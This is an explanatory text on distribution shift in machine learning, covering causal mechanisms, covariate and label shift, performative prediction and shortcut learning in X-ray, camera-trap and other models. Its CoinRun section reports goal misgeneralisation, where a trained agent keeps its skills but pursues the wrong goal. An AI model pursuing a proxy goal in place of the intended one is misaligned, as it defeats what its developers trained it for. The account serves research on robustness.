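A feature that is independent of Y can still help predict Y by removing noise from other features. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) describes such features, known as suppressors. Suppose U₂ comes entirely from the cold air in the clinic, and somebody records the temperature. The temperature alone does not help predict the disease, but subtracting its effect from the cough score gives Y exactly.

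In practice nobody knows the true distribution p. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), picks the rule with the lowest average error on the training data. Learning theory limits how much worse that rule can do on new cases. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen give a classic bound for yes-or-no predictions. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule in the class under consideration satisfies

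error on new cases ≤ training error + √( [h(ln(2m/h) + 1) + ln(4/δ)] / m )

Here m is the number of training examples and h is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that rules in the class can divide into two groups in every possible way. For straight lines on a plot of two features, h is 3. With δ = 0.05 and 10,000 examples, the square root is 0.058, so a line that misclassifies 10% of the training cases will almost certainly misclassify less than 16% of new ones. With a million examples, the square root falls to 0.007.

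The bound requires no assumption about causes, but it relies on i.i.d. data in two places. First, the training error is an average over independent draws from p, so it approaches the true error under p as m grows. Second, the "new cases" are also drawn from p. If they come from a different distribution q, the bound still holds for the error under p but gives no guarantee about the error under q, however large m is.

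A small enough change in distribution raises the error rate only slightly, if at all. If no event's probability differs by more than d between p and q, the error rate can't rise by more than d, because making an error is itself an event. But d is often large even when the change looks trivial. If a hospital buys a scanner that produces slightly brighter images, nearly every image may be altered, making d close to 1, even though doctors hardly notice the difference.

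### Mechanisms that change separately

Predicting what happens after a larger change requires an assumption about how distributions change. In the standard example, Schölkopf and von Kügelgen imagine two sets of altitude and temperature records from weather stations, one from Austria and one from Switzerland. The two countries probably have different proportions of high stations, so p(altitude) differs. But the same physics makes high places cold in both, so p(temperature | altitude) should be similar.

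Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of high stations and 10% of low stations are cold in both Austria and Switzerland, but that 20% of stations are high in Austria and 50% in Switzerland. A model trained in Austria to predict temperature from altitude will work in Switzerland, because high and low stations are each as likely to be cold there as in Austria. A model trained in Austria to predict altitude from temperature will not work there, because the probability that a cold station is high is 0.18 / 0.26, or about 0.69, in Austria and 0.45 / 0.50 = 0.90 in Switzerland.

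According to the principle of independent causal mechanisms, which generalises this example, the mechanisms that produce a system's variables neither influence nor carry information about one another. The first part is the autonomy assumed in the job-training model. Methods that infer causal direction by comparing description lengths are based on the second. Independent mechanisms can still produce dependent variables, as they do with altitude and temperature.

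Economists had similar ideas much earlier. Schölkopf and colleagues trace the principle to Trygve Haavelmo, who assumed that changing one equation of a causal model leaves the others unchanged, and to Herbert Simon, who held that the true causal order is the one that stays the same under the right kind of intervention.

According to the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, small changes in a distribution usually come from changes in only a few mechanisms. Suppose dust exposure, C, varies more in a new factory. In the causal factorisation, p(c) p(y | c) p(s | y), only the first factor changes. The reversed chain S → Y → C fits the original data just as well, but its factors p(s), p(y | s) and p(c | y) all change.

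Both ideas are assumptions. When a distribution changes, at least one of its mechanisms must have changed, but many may have. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) treats independence as plausible for a mechanism of nature that works the same way whatever its input. Independence is less plausible when people choose the input with the mechanism in mind. If a drug becomes less effective, doctors may prescribe larger doses, so the distribution of doses (the cause) changes along with the drug's effect (the mechanism).

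An unmeasured cause can also make a correlation change between settings. Norwegian stations are colder than Austrian ones at the same altitude because Norway is further north. If the records omit latitude, p(temperature | altitude) differs between the countries even though the physics is the same. Selecting only the cases with a particular value of a common effect, as hospital records do, generally changes both p(cause) and p(effect | cause).

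### Four changes to one example

Suppose someone trains the predictor 0.2C + 0.8S in one factory and uses it unchanged in another. Its error depends on which mechanism differs:

| Change in the new factory | 0.2C + 0.8S | C alone | Best predictor after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| C has a different variance | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| The noise in S has variance v | 0.04 + 0.64v | 1 | v / (1 + v) |
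| S reverses, S := −Y + U₂ | 5.96 | 1 | 0.2 |
| C has twice the effect, Y := 2C + U₁ | 0.24 | 2 | 0.2 |

A new spread of C does no harm, because what the predictor misses, 0.2U₁ − 0.8U₂, does not contain C. Bayes' theorem gives the general reason:

p(y | c, s) = p(y | c) p(s | y) / Σ p(y′ | c) p(s | y′)

where the sum runs over all values y′ of Y. The factor p(c) appeared in both the numerator and the denominator and has cancelled. More generally, if the features include every other variable in the graph, the best predictor of Y depends only on the mechanism that produces Y and the mechanisms that produce its direct effects. Changes anywhere else cancel in the same way.

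They might not cancel if some variables are missing from the features. The best predictor from S alone is (8/9)S, with an error of 0.22. If the variance of C rises from 1 to 9, this predictor's error rises to 0.32, even though the mechanisms that produce the disease and the cough stay the same.

When S becomes noisier, the trained predictor remains better than C alone until v reaches 1.5, six times the original noise. S is still informative at that point, since retraining would reduce the error from 1 to 0.6, but the old weight of 0.8 is too large for the new noise.

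A reversal increases the error far more. It could happen if the new factory's clinic gave the sickest workers so much cough medicine that they coughed least. The predictor would then miss Y by 1.6C + 1.8U₁ − 0.8U₂, for an error of 2.56 + 3.24 + 0.16 = 5.96, while always predicting the average would have an error of only 2. S would still carry as much information as before, and 0.2C − 0.8S would again have an error of 0.2, but nobody would know to flip the sign without new data on the disease.

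Complete reversals are probably rare. If S only weakens, to kY + U₂, the trained predictor remains better than C alone until k falls to about 0.32. If S reverses in some new factories and stays the same in the rest, C alone has the lower average error only when the reversals occur in more than about 14% of the new factories. Whether to use the symptom therefore depends on how often and how much its mechanism changes.

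Clark and colleagues tested a feature of this kind in a controlled experiment. They put a translucent watermark on 80% of dog pictures and 20% of cat pictures, then trained neural networks to tell dogs from cats. They measured the probability that a network gave a random dog picture a higher "dog" score than a random cat picture. This probability was 0.92 on new pictures with the same watermark pattern, 0.86 on pictures without watermarks and 0.79 when half of each animal's pictures had one. For networks trained on the balanced pattern, it was about 0.89 on all three. Training on the 80/20 pattern therefore raised the probability by about 0.03 while that pattern lasted and lowered it by about 0.10 when the watermark became uninformative.

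In the table's last row, the mechanism of the disease itself changes, perhaps because the new factory's dust contains more silica. The predictor that uses C alone is causal, because C is a cause of Y, but its error doubles. The trained predictor does much better because the coughing reflects the extra disease, whatever produced it. No change in the distribution of C or in the mechanism of S can affect the error of the predictor that uses C alone, which is the basis of a worst-case guarantee for causal predictors. But the guarantee requires the mechanism of Y to stay the same.

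Before anyone has diagnosed the new workers, an analyst could at least check whether dust and coughing vary together as they used to. This can reveal that something has changed without revealing what. Suppose the variance of S has risen from 2.25 to 8.25 and its covariance with C from 1 to 2. Two different changes fit these numbers exactly:

| Possible change | 0.2C + 0.8S | C alone |
|---|---|---|
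| S := 2Y + U₂ | 1.16 | 1 |
| Y := 2C + U₁, with the variance of U₁ now 4 | 0.36 | 5 |

C alone is slightly better if the cough score has become more sensitive, but far worse if the disease has changed. Each explanation involves a change in only one mechanism, so the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis gives no reason to prefer either.

A predictor can also become less accurate in a new setting when no mechanism changes. *Out-of-Variable Generalization for Discriminative Models* (Guo, Wildberger and Schölkopf, 2023) points out that environments can differ in which variables people measure. If the new factory does not score coughs, an analyst might fill in the average, which is zero. The predictor then becomes 0.2C, with an error of 1.64, compared with 1 for a predictor trained on C alone.

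### Covariate shift, label shift and concept shift

Machine-learning researchers usually classify distribution shifts without a causal graph, by comparing the old and new distributions of the features X and the target Y. In a covariate shift, p(x) changes and p(y | x) stays the same. In a label shift, also called prior probability shift or target shift, p(y) changes and p(x | y) stays the same. *Shift Happens* (2021) reserves "concept shift" for cases where both p(y | x) and p(x | y) change but either p(x) or p(y) stays the same, though many researchers use the term for any change in p(y | x).

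The principle of independent mechanisms connects the first two types to causal direction. When the distribution of the cause changes, the result is a covariate shift if X causes Y, as with altitude and temperature, and a label shift if Y causes X. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* gives the example of handwritten digits, where the writer's intention to write a 7 causes the image, and a model has to infer the intention from the image.

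The same change can be a covariate shift or a label shift, depending on which features the model uses. A change in the distribution of dust exposure is a covariate shift for a model that uses both C and S, but a label shift for a model that uses S alone, because p(y) changes and p(s | y) does not. *Semi-Generative Modelling* (2018) studies models with both cause and effect features, and notes that covariate shift holds for such models only if the change of environment does not act directly on the effects.

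Under **covariate shift**, p(y | x) stays the same, so the ideal predictor stays ideal. But a trained model only approximates it, and may do so poorly where training data were scarce. Suppose Y = X² exactly, X is always 0, 1 or 2, and the model is a straight line. In training, X is 2 in 1% of cases and otherwise 0 or 1 equally often. The best-fitting line then predicts about 2.2 at X = 2, where the true value is 4. If X is 2 in half of the new cases and 1 in the other half, the model will do badly.

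One remedy is importance weighting, which multiplies each training case's contribution by q(x) / p(x), the ratio of its new frequency to its old one. Here the cases at X = 2 get a weight of 50, those at X = 1 a weight of about 1 and those at X = 0 a weight of zero. The best line becomes 3X − 2, which is exact at both 1 and 2. But weighting requires every kind of input in the new setting to occur in training as well, a condition called overlap. If X had never been 2 in training, there would have been no such cases to weight, and Y = X would have fitted the data as well as Y = X². Weighting also makes the result depend heavily on a few cases, so noise in those cases affects it more.

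A well-specified model, one that can represent the true p(y | x), does not need the weights. In this example, a model that fits a parabola would recover Y = X² from the rare cases at X = 2. Ge, Tang and colleagues proved in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) that, for a large set of such problems, choosing the parameters that make the training data most probable is the best method in the worst case, up to a constant factor. Their result does not require a limit on the ratio q(x) / p(x), because the correct formula also holds for inputs that were rare in training.

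A larger shift requires more data. Estimating the effect of dust on disease from n workers adds roughly 1/n to the error, multiplied by the ratio of the new variance of C to the old one. With 1,000 workers and a hundredfold rise in that variance, the extra error is about 0.1.

Ge and colleagues argue that large modern models are flexible enough to be approximately well-specified, but this seems a weak reason to expect neural networks to cope with covariate shift. Their main theorem assumes a unique best fit and a sample large relative to the number of parameters, and many neural networks meet neither condition. A model that can represent the true relation may still learn a different one where it has few training examples. For misspecified models, Ge and colleagues show that ordinary fitting is no longer optimal and that weighting is optimal in some cases. *When is Importance Weighting Correction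 Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) also warns that a misspecified model fitted without weights can end up far from the best available one.

**Label shift.** The barometer illustrates this type if the task is to infer from the instrument whether the pressure has fallen. In the original example, where the pressure falls on 30% of days and the instrument is right 90% of the time, a drop means a fall with probability 0.79. In a calmer region where the pressure falls on only 5% of days, the same instrument gives 0.045 / 0.14, or about 0.32. The old predictor is badly wrong there, but Bayes' theorem can correct it:

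q(y | x) ∝ p(y | x) q(y) / p(y)

where q is the new distribution. The correction needs the new frequency q(y). It is possible to estimate this without measuring the pressure, because if the pressure falls on a proportion π of days, the barometer drops on 0.9π + 0.1(1 − π) of them. If it drops on 14% of days, then π is 0.05. This works only if different values of q(y) would produce different distributions of X, and only if every class of Y appeared in training.

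With two classes, correcting for label shift multiplies all the odds by the same number, so the ranking of cases doesn't change. A model used only to pick out the ten most suspicious X-rays from a pile can therefore go uncorrected after such a shift, although its probabilities will be wrong.

**Concept shift** has no general correction because, as *Shift Happens* notes, the relation between X and Y has changed in an unknown way. The predictor may get only slightly worse, as 0.2C + 0.8S did when dust became twice as harmful, or it may become worse than useless, as when the cough score reversed. Fixing the predictor usually takes new cases with known outcomes or outside knowledge of what changed.

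New features without outcomes generally cannot show which type of shift has occurred. *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (2022) reports that estimates based on covariate shift and on label shift tend to differ conspicuously, and *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) also finds that, in its setting, data alone cannot decide between the two. Suppose all that anyone knows about the new region is that the barometer drops on 14% of days instead of 34%:

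| Assumption | Days on which the pressure falls | Probability of a fall, given a drop |
|---|---|---|
| Label shift | 5% | 0.32 |
| Covariate shift | 15% | 0.79 |
| A less sensitive barometer | 30% | 0.50 |

Causal knowledge rules out the middle row, since barometers do not affect the pressure. Choosing between the other two requires checking the instrument.

### When acting on a prediction changes the setting

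In these examples the change came from outside, but people can also cause it by using a model's predictions. Robert Lucas made this argument in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) about the economic models that governments used to choose policies. The equations in those models summarise people's decisions, which depend partly on what people expect the government to do, so a new policy changes the equations. This is now known as the Lucas critique.

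In one of his examples, people spend in proportion to their expected long-run income, which they estimate from past income. An equation that predicts spending from past income therefore forecasts well. If the government then announces a permanent income supplement, people who believe the announcement raise their spending at once by the full amount. The equation predicts a smaller rise, as if the first payment might be temporary. With plausible settings for his formula (a discount factor of 0.95 and a weight of 0.6 on the past), the equation predicts only 43% of the true effect in the first period.

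The error can also go on indefinitely. If workers and firms expect inflation of 2%, a year of 4% inflation may raise output, because sellers mistake some of the general price rise for higher demand for their own goods. The records then show a reliable trade-off between inflation and output. In Lucas's model the relation is

output = trend + b × (inflation − expected inflation)

If b is 0.5, output rises by 1% in the surprise year. But if the government aims for 4% every year, people come to expect it, the term in brackets becomes zero and output returns to its trend. The coefficient b also shrinks when the general price level becomes more volatile, because sellers then attribute less of any price change to conditions in their own market.

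Lucas also estimated how large such errors could be for a tax credit on investment. Standard estimates treated the credit as permanent, but firms that expect it to end soon hurry to invest while it lasts. For a credit that is usually absent for five years and then available for one, he calculated an effect about 4.5 times the standard estimate. This figure comes from a simplified model in which firms adjust within a year, and he expected a more realistic model to give a somewhat smaller ratio.

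Lucas did not dispute that the existing models forecast well, but he argued that this was no evidence that they could be used to evaluate policies. In causal terms, the fitted equations were not autonomous mechanisms. His solution was to model how people form expectations and to evaluate stable policy rules that people understand. This approach still assumes autonomy, but at a deeper level, such as people's preferences and the available technology.

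*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies the same problem for machine learning. A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The paper uses D(θ) to denote the distribution that results from using a model with parameters θ. In causal terms, this is the distribution after an intervention that sets the model's parameters to θ.

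Their simplest example is a biased coin, which we can read as a loan. X is 1 for applicants who look risky and −1 for those who look safe. The model predicts default with probability 1/2 + θX, and the true probability is

1/2 + μX + εθX

where ε measures how strongly the prediction affects the outcome. Let μ and ε both be 0.2. Before the bank uses any model, risky applicants default 70% of the time. A model trained on those data predicts 70%, but once the bank acts on it, 74% default. A retrained model predicts 74%, and 74.8% default. Retraining converges to a prediction of 75%, which is then exactly right.

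Perdomo and colleagues call this end point performatively stable, because retraining on the data that the model produces gives the same model again. In the example it is θ = μ/(1 − ε). The lowest squared error comes instead from θ = μ/(1 − 2ε), which predicts an 83% chance of default for risky applicants, of whom about 77% then default. The prediction is too high, but it pushes more of them into default and so makes the outcomes less uncertain, which lowers the squared error from 0.1875 at the stable point to 0.1833. A bank that chose its model purely for accuracy would therefore overstate the risk and cause extra defaults among its riskier customers.

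Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges quickly if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (curved upwards by at least some minimum amount everywhere) and if small changes in the model have small enough effects on the data. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes a navigation system that sends everyone leaving a concert down the same side road, which then becomes congested. If the system then learned to send everyone down the main road, that road would be congested next time, and the recommendation would keep switching between the two.

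A system that chose between the two recommendations at random would avoid this cycle. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a large family of learning algorithms converges to stability however the data respond to the model. The algorithms only need sublinear regret, which means their average shortfall against the best fixed model shrinks to zero. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) aims to find stable random mixtures of models with fewer deployments, which matters because each deployment affects real borrowers or drivers.

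The basic theory assumes that using the same model twice produces the same distribution both times. This is doubtful if people learn, since borrowers who have worked out how to score well on a credit model will not forget it when the bank changes models. Kehrenberg and colleagues also cover versions of the theory in which the distribution depends on the environment's history.

When people try to change what a model predicts about them, the causal structure affects whether the actual outcome changes too. In the factory, a worker who reduces her dust exposure lowers both the predicted and the actual severity of her disease. If she suppresses her cough instead, she lowers only the predicted severity. Kehrenberg and colleagues give the example of a family that buys books because a model uses the number of books at home to predict a student's success. That number was informative because families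 who value knowledge tend to own more books, and it becomes less informative once other families buy books to improve the prediction.

Sometimes people use a model's predictions to prevent the outcome it predicts. Some American school districts predict which students are unlikely to graduate and give those students extra help. If the help works, poor attendance may no longer predict failure to graduate in the district's records. A model retrained on those records could then stop flagging students with poor attendance, even though they would still be unlikely to graduate without the help.

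## Models that learned the wrong correlation

Clark and colleagues planted the watermark that misled their dog and cat networks, so they knew what to look for. Other models have learned similar correlations that nobody planted. Researchers call a correlation a shortcut when a model relies on it instead of the relation its designers intended.

A feature can be useful for prediction even if it doesn't cause the target. Pneumonia leaves a shadow on a chest X-ray. The shadow doesn't cause the disease, but designers want a model to use it because pneumonia produces it in much the same way everywhere. Shortcuts cause problems because their link to the target depends on where the data came from.

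### Animals in unfamiliar places

Biologists monitor wildlife with camera traps, fixed cameras triggered when something warm or moving passes. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) used 57,868 pictures from 20 such cameras in the American Southwest to test whether a classifier trained at some locations works at others. They trained a neural network to recognise 15 kinds of animal, using pictures that ten of the cameras took on even-numbered days. It was wrong on 19% of the pictures the same cameras took on odd-numbered days, and on 41% of the pictures from nine randomly chosen new locations. The mix of species was similar in both test sets, so it probably does not explain the difference.

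Location is a common cause here, since it determines the scenery and influences which species walk past. The rocks and bushes in a picture are therefore correlated with the species. If one training camera photographs mostly bobcats, a network can lower its training error by linking that camera's rocks to bobcats, but the link is useless at a camera with different rocks.

To reduce the role of the scenery, Beery and colleagues cropped the pictures to the animal. The error rates fell to 8% at the training locations and 20% at the new ones. The gap shrank from 22 percentage points to about 11, but the error rate at the new locations was still more than twice as high. How much of the gap was due to the scenery is hard to determine, because a rectangular crop still contains some background and the cameras also differ in lighting and type of flash. Cropping also makes the animal larger in the picture,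 which should help at any location.

The paper opens with three photographs of cows, which a commercial system recognised on a pasture but not by the sea. These only illustrate the idea, and the camera-trap figures are much better evidence that recognition can fail in new places.

### Pneumonia and the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. They trained networks on images from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2% of the images showed pneumonia, and from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% did. They used images from Indiana, where 1.0% showed pneumonia, as the outside test.

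The AUC is the probability that a network gives a randomly chosen image with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen image without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The network trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those hospitals but only 0.815 on images from Indiana.

Much of the 0.931 AUC came from the difference in disease rates between Mount Sinai and the NIH. Roughly 92% of the pneumonia images in the joint test set came from Mount Sinai, and roughly 80% of the other images came from the NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without looking at the X-rays, would give an AUC of about (0.92 + 0.80) / 2 = 0.86, counting ties as half. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for this rule.

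A network trained to identify the hospital from an image was right for more than 99.9% of the images from both training hospitals. Technicians place metal markers on patients to show left and right, and the markers differ between hospitals, but most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify the hospital. Within Mount Sinai, a network could also distinguish images from the inpatient wards and the emergency department without error. Pneumonia rates in the two were 41% and 33%, respectively.

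The pooled network's AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH, the two hospitals it was trained on. Its AUC in Indiana was 0.815, no worse than at either training hospital and better than the 0.756 and 0.725 that networks trained on only one hospital achieved there. Pooling made the internal test score a poor guide to the network's performance at a new hospital, but it does not seem to have made the network worse at finding pneumonia there.

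A further experiment varied the correlation itself. Zech and colleagues assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with pneumonia in 5% of patients overall. The sets differed only in how the cases were divided between the hospitals:

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
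| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the rates were equal, the network did as well in Indiana as at the hospitals it was trained on. As the rates became more unequal, it did better at the training hospitals and worse in Indiana. The Indiana figures are rough because that collection contained only 39 cases of pneumonia. The comparison is still the most convincing part of the study, because the correlation between hospital and disease was the only thing deliberately changed.

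### COVID-19 and the source of the image

In 2020, several research teams reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way to find out what such networks learn. The 408 positive images came from scientific publications and websites, and the 112,120 negative ones came from the NIH collection that Zech and colleagues also used. Any consistent difference between the two sources therefore predicted the disease perfectly.

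A second dataset, from Valencia in Spain, seemed safer because its positive and negative images came from similar hospitals. Networks trained on either dataset had an AUC above 0.99 on new images from the same dataset, but between 0.70 and 0.76 on images from the other. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so the networks lost about half or more of their advantage over guessing.

DeGrave and colleagues looked for the shortcuts with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. The maps often highlighted the left-right markers and the edges of the image. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because Clark and colleagues found that five popular saliency methods highlighted their watermark even when it had been uninformative in training or absent from the training images.

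Editing the images gave better evidence. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image. The marker from the positive image raised the network's predicted odds of COVID-19 for the negative image about a million-fold. Swapping random patches of the same size rarely had so large an effect. In another negative image, moving the patient's shoulders up to the top corners raised the predicted odds about 700-fold. These edits are interventions because they change one feature and leave the lungs unchanged.

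Testing a model on outside data may not reveal a shortcut that also works there. In both datasets, networks could recognise a patient's sex and whether the X-rays had passed through the body from the front or the back. If either is also related to COVID-19 at the new hospital, some of the remaining score of 0.70 to 0.76 has nothing to do with the lungs. According to the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), where the researchers worked, clinical use of such models was probably rare or nonexistent, partly because doctors usually diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test.

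### A coin at the end of the level

Reinforcement learning agents, which are systems that learn by trial and error to choose actions that earn a reward, can also pick up shortcuts. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin earned a reward, and in training it always lay at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall.

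After training, the agent reliably reached the end of the level, where the coin was. Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged enemies and jumped obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. They call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent keeps its skills in the new setting but uses them to pursue something other than what its training rewarded.

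An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it fairly often. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59% of levels after the coin was moved, while a comparison agent with no reason to seek the coin got it in 55.5%. Nearly all of the first agent's successes were therefore probably accidental.

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Colour and shape had predicted the reward equally well in training, so the preference for colour must have come from the network or the way it learned.

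### Why ordinary training finds shortcuts

Models learn shortcuts in ordinary training partly because shortcuts often lower the error on the training data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious lesions. The doctors may have known things that the photographs don't show, so even the best possible predictor on those photographs would use the ink. But the ink is missing when the network examines a lesion before a doctor does.

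Shortcuts are also often easier to learn. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) explain in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* that once a model has learned a shortcut, the examples it confidently gets right have little further effect on training. With the usual loss, −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, each example pushes the model's score in the right direction with a strength of 1 − p. An example with p = 0.99 therefore pushes a fiftieth as hard as one with p = 0.5.

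One common test is to predict from photographs of celebrities whether a person is blond. The dataset contains very few blond men, so a network can label nearly all the men correctly by recognising that they are men. Once it does so confidently, those photographs produce little error for training to correct, so the network learns little about hair from them. The few blond men still produce large errors, but the network can eliminate these by memorising the individual photographs. In experiments by Li and colleagues, ordinary training reached 92.4% accuracy overall but 50.5% on the worst-performing group.

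A standard test does not reveal the problem, because researchers usually set aside a random part of the data for it, so the shortcut is as common in the test as in training. If the background matches the animal in 95% of pictures, a network that uses only the background scores 95% on the test, even though it is wrong on every picture where the two don't match. It may score higher than a network that recognises the animal itself 90% of the time.

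### Models with equal scores

A model can also learn a shortcut that gives no lower training error than the intended rule. In CoinRun, running to the right earned exactly the same training reward as seeking the coin. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source.

Suppose Y = X₁ and, in the training data, X₂ always equals X₁. Then every predictor of the form

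wX₁ + (1 − w)X₂

is perfect, whatever the value of w. Now let X₂ become independent of X₁, with both having mean 0 and variance 1. The squared error becomes 2(1 − w)². It is still zero if w = 1, but if w = 0 it is 2, twice the error of always predicting the average.

The training data do not determine w, so its value depends on the details of the training procedure. Gradient descent, the usual method of improving a model in small steps, gives w = 1/2 if both weights start at zero. Recording X₂ in units a tenth as large makes its values ten times larger, and gradient descent then puts about 99% of the weight on X₂. The training error stays the same, but the error after conditions change rises from 0.5 to 1.96.

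D'Amour and colleagues looked for this problem in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from patient records. They trained models that were identical except for arbitrary choices such as the random starting point, and found evidence of underspecification in every area. Models with equal scores on ordinary tests behaved differently on tests designed to probe a particular weakness. In the watermark experiment, the networks' AUCs similarly varied more than four times as much across 25 training runs once the watermark became uninformative, although some of this variation came from differences in the training pictures.

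The remedy depends on the problem. A network that relies on the ink marks has to give up some accuracy on the training distribution to become more reliable elsewhere. In the coin example, a better model exists that performs just as well in training, and the difficulty is selecting it. An extra test with the coin moved would be enough to distinguish the two kinds of agent.

### Harder data or a broken correlation

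A fall in accuracy does not prove that a model relied on a shortcut, because the new data may be harder. *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review* (Beery, Morris and Yang, 2019) attributes the poor results of camera-trap models in new regions both to changed backgrounds and to species that the models had never seen. A network cannot name a species that was missing from its training data, whatever features it uses.

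Accuracy can also fall without a change of hospital. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) found that a COVID-19 model's AUC fell from 0.76 on one set of patients to 0.67 on another set from the same institution. The second set ran until January 2022, almost a year longer than the first. A shortcut may have stopped working, but the disease, the patients or the image quality may also have changed.

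To separate these possibilities, one can train a second model of the same kind on the new distribution and compare the two on the same new test cases. The rise in error then splits into two parts:

total rise = (old model on new data − new model on new data) + (new model on new data − old model on old data)

The first bracket is the error that a model suited to the new data would avoid. The second is how much harder the new data are to predict. In the factory example, a much noisier cough score raised the old predictor's error from 0.2 to 1, and retraining would have reduced it to 0.6. Half of the rise comes from using the old weights, and the other half from the cough score being less informative. If the cough score reverses instead, the whole rise comes from using the old weights.

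The networks' AUC fell when the watermark became uninformative. By this measure, about three quarters of that fall was avoidable, and the rest came from losing the useful information the watermark had provided.

New data can also be easier. Zech and colleagues' NIH-trained network had an AUC of 0.750 on NIH images and 0.695 on Mount Sinai images. A network trained at Mount Sinai scored 0.802 on Mount Sinai images, so the NIH network's lower score there doesn't show that those images were harder.

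The new model in this comparison may also have learned a shortcut, as networks trained on the Valencia images apparently did when they scored above 0.99 on images from the same source. The network at Mount Sinai could have used differences between departments. The comparison also can't show that the avoidable part came from a shortcut. A straight line fitted to a curve will predict poorly on new inputs even if its only feature is the true cause, and so will a causal model if the disease itself has changed.

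Identifying a shortcut therefore requires changing the suspected feature, such as by moving the coin or swapping the X-ray markers, while leaving everything else alone. If the output changes but the correct answer does not, the model was using that feature. Where editing is impossible, researchers can vary the correlation in the training data, as Zech and colleagues did with the pneumonia rates. They can also rule out specific rival explanations. DeGrave and colleagues' Spanish patients might have had COVID-19 without visible signs, so the researchers repeated the test counting only patients in whom a radiologist had seen signs, and found that the gap remained.

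### Broad data and large models

More data help if they include cases where the shortcut fails. Langosco and colleagues found that agents were much more likely to go for the coin if it was placed randomly in just 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coin over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for an agent to find it anywhere. By contrast, the agent that got the coin in 59% of levels had trained on 100,000 different levels, all with the coin at the end.

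Similarly, when Beery and colleagues trained on all the cropped camera-trap images from their training locations instead of a quarter of them, accuracy at new locations rose only from 80.6% to 83.4%. More pictures with the same backgrounds do little to help a model separate the animals from those backgrounds. Combining data from different sources can even create a shortcut if the disease is more common in some sources than in others, as happened with the X-rays.

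Models trained on very broad data do better than this. In *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested BioCLIP 2, which can classify more than 800,000 species, at 546 camera traps without training it on the individual sites. When given a list of the species expected at each site, it was more than 90% accurate at 161 of them. At another 162, its accuracy was between 50% and 80%. This is progress, but the model is not reliable enough to use at a new site without checking its accuracy there.

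Adapting the model to a site can make it less accurate if the further training ties it too closely to one period there. Jeon and colleagues took 20 of the cameras, trained BioCLIP 2 further on each camera's past pictures and tested it on pictures from the following period. Average accuracy fell from 75.8% to 53.2%. They attribute the drop to the small and very uneven numbers of pictures per species, and to changes in the animals and background over time. With training methods that change fewer parameters and compensate for the uneven numbers, accuracy rose to 82.2%.

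Changing what a model has to learn is another approach. An ordinary classifier learns p(y | x), the probability of each label given the input. A generative classifier learns p(x | y), how probable the whole input is under each label, and then uses Bayes' theorem to find the most probable label. It can't stop once it has found an easy clue, because it has to account for the rest of the picture or text as well. Li and colleagues compared the two approaches on five standard benchmarks, training every model from scratch. The figures are percentages of correct answers, with "hard" meaning a new setting, the group with the lowest accuracy, or both:

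| Benchmark | Ordinary, overall | Ordinary, hard | Generative, overall | Generative, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds on land or water backgrounds | 88.8 | 32.2 | 96.8 | 79.4 |
| Blond hair | 92.4 | 50.5 | 91.2 | 69.4 |
| Tissue slides | 95.2 | 78.3 | 98.3 | 90.8 |
| Satellite images | 51.1 | 27.5 | 62.8 | 35.8 |
| Online comments | 90.6 | 53.3 | 79.8 | 61.4 |

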